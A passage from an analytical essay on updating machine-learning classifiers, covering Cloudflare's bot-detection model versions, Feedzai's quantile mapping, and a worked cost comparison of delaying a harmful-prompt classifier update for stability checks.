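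Cloudflare lets its bot-detection customers stay on an older model and notifies them by email and on their dashboard before a new one becomes the default, according to Cloudflare's *Machine Learning models*. Once a customer on an older model turns on automatic updates, its scores change immediately. The delay gives customers time to prepare, but only if they can compare the two models on their own traffic. A developer could make this possible by returning both scores for a few weeks.

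Feedzai's quantile mapping removes the need to notify clients of updates, and Correia and colleagues say that this brought one update forward by ten weeks. That is the company's own estimate, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated it or describe a comparable update that was coordinated with clients. If the estimate is right, a client with 1,000 frauds a week would have caught about 110 more over the ten weeks, because the update raised the share of fraud caught by 1.1 percentage points. The paper also presents it as an advantage that clients needn't know about an update, but a client that doesn't know the model has changed has no reason to check whether it now treats some of the client's customers worse.

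### Do stability checks keep weaker models in service?

Correia and colleagues warn of "model stagnation", in which old models stay in use because upgrading costs too much. Stability checks can contribute to this. Dadok points out that any improvement is also a change, and a model that catches more harm will often flag more. In world A, an operator that rejected every candidate outside the 10% band would keep missing 200 harmful prompts a day instead of 50. The old model may also get worse in the meantime. Cloudflare no longer maintains its older models and warns that they may lose accuracy as traffic changes. A customer still using the early 2024 version has missed improvements in detecting bots that use home internet connections or randomise their behaviour.

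A candidate that fails the check need not be rejected. In world A, it needs only a higher threshold and a second test. Whether the check is worth the delay depends on how long it takes and how often candidates are like the one in world B. If labelling and retesting take two days, waiting in world A leads to 2 × 150 = 300 missed harmful prompts. In world B, releasing the candidate unchecked and noticing the problem after 30 days leads to 30 × 100 = 3,000. Counting only missed harmful prompts, the check is worthwhile if more than about 9% of candidates are like the one in world B. If the check took ten weeks, waiting in world A would lead to 10,500 missed prompts, and the 9% would rise to 78%.

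The objection is therefore strong against slow checks, such as waiting for hundreds of customers to change their thresholds, but weak against a few days of labelling. An operator could save even those days by releasing the new classifier first and keeping the old classifier ready to take over again, but this works only for problems that people notice quickly. In world B, users would soon complain about 400 more wrong flags a day, but few people would report the 100 extra harmful prompts that got through.
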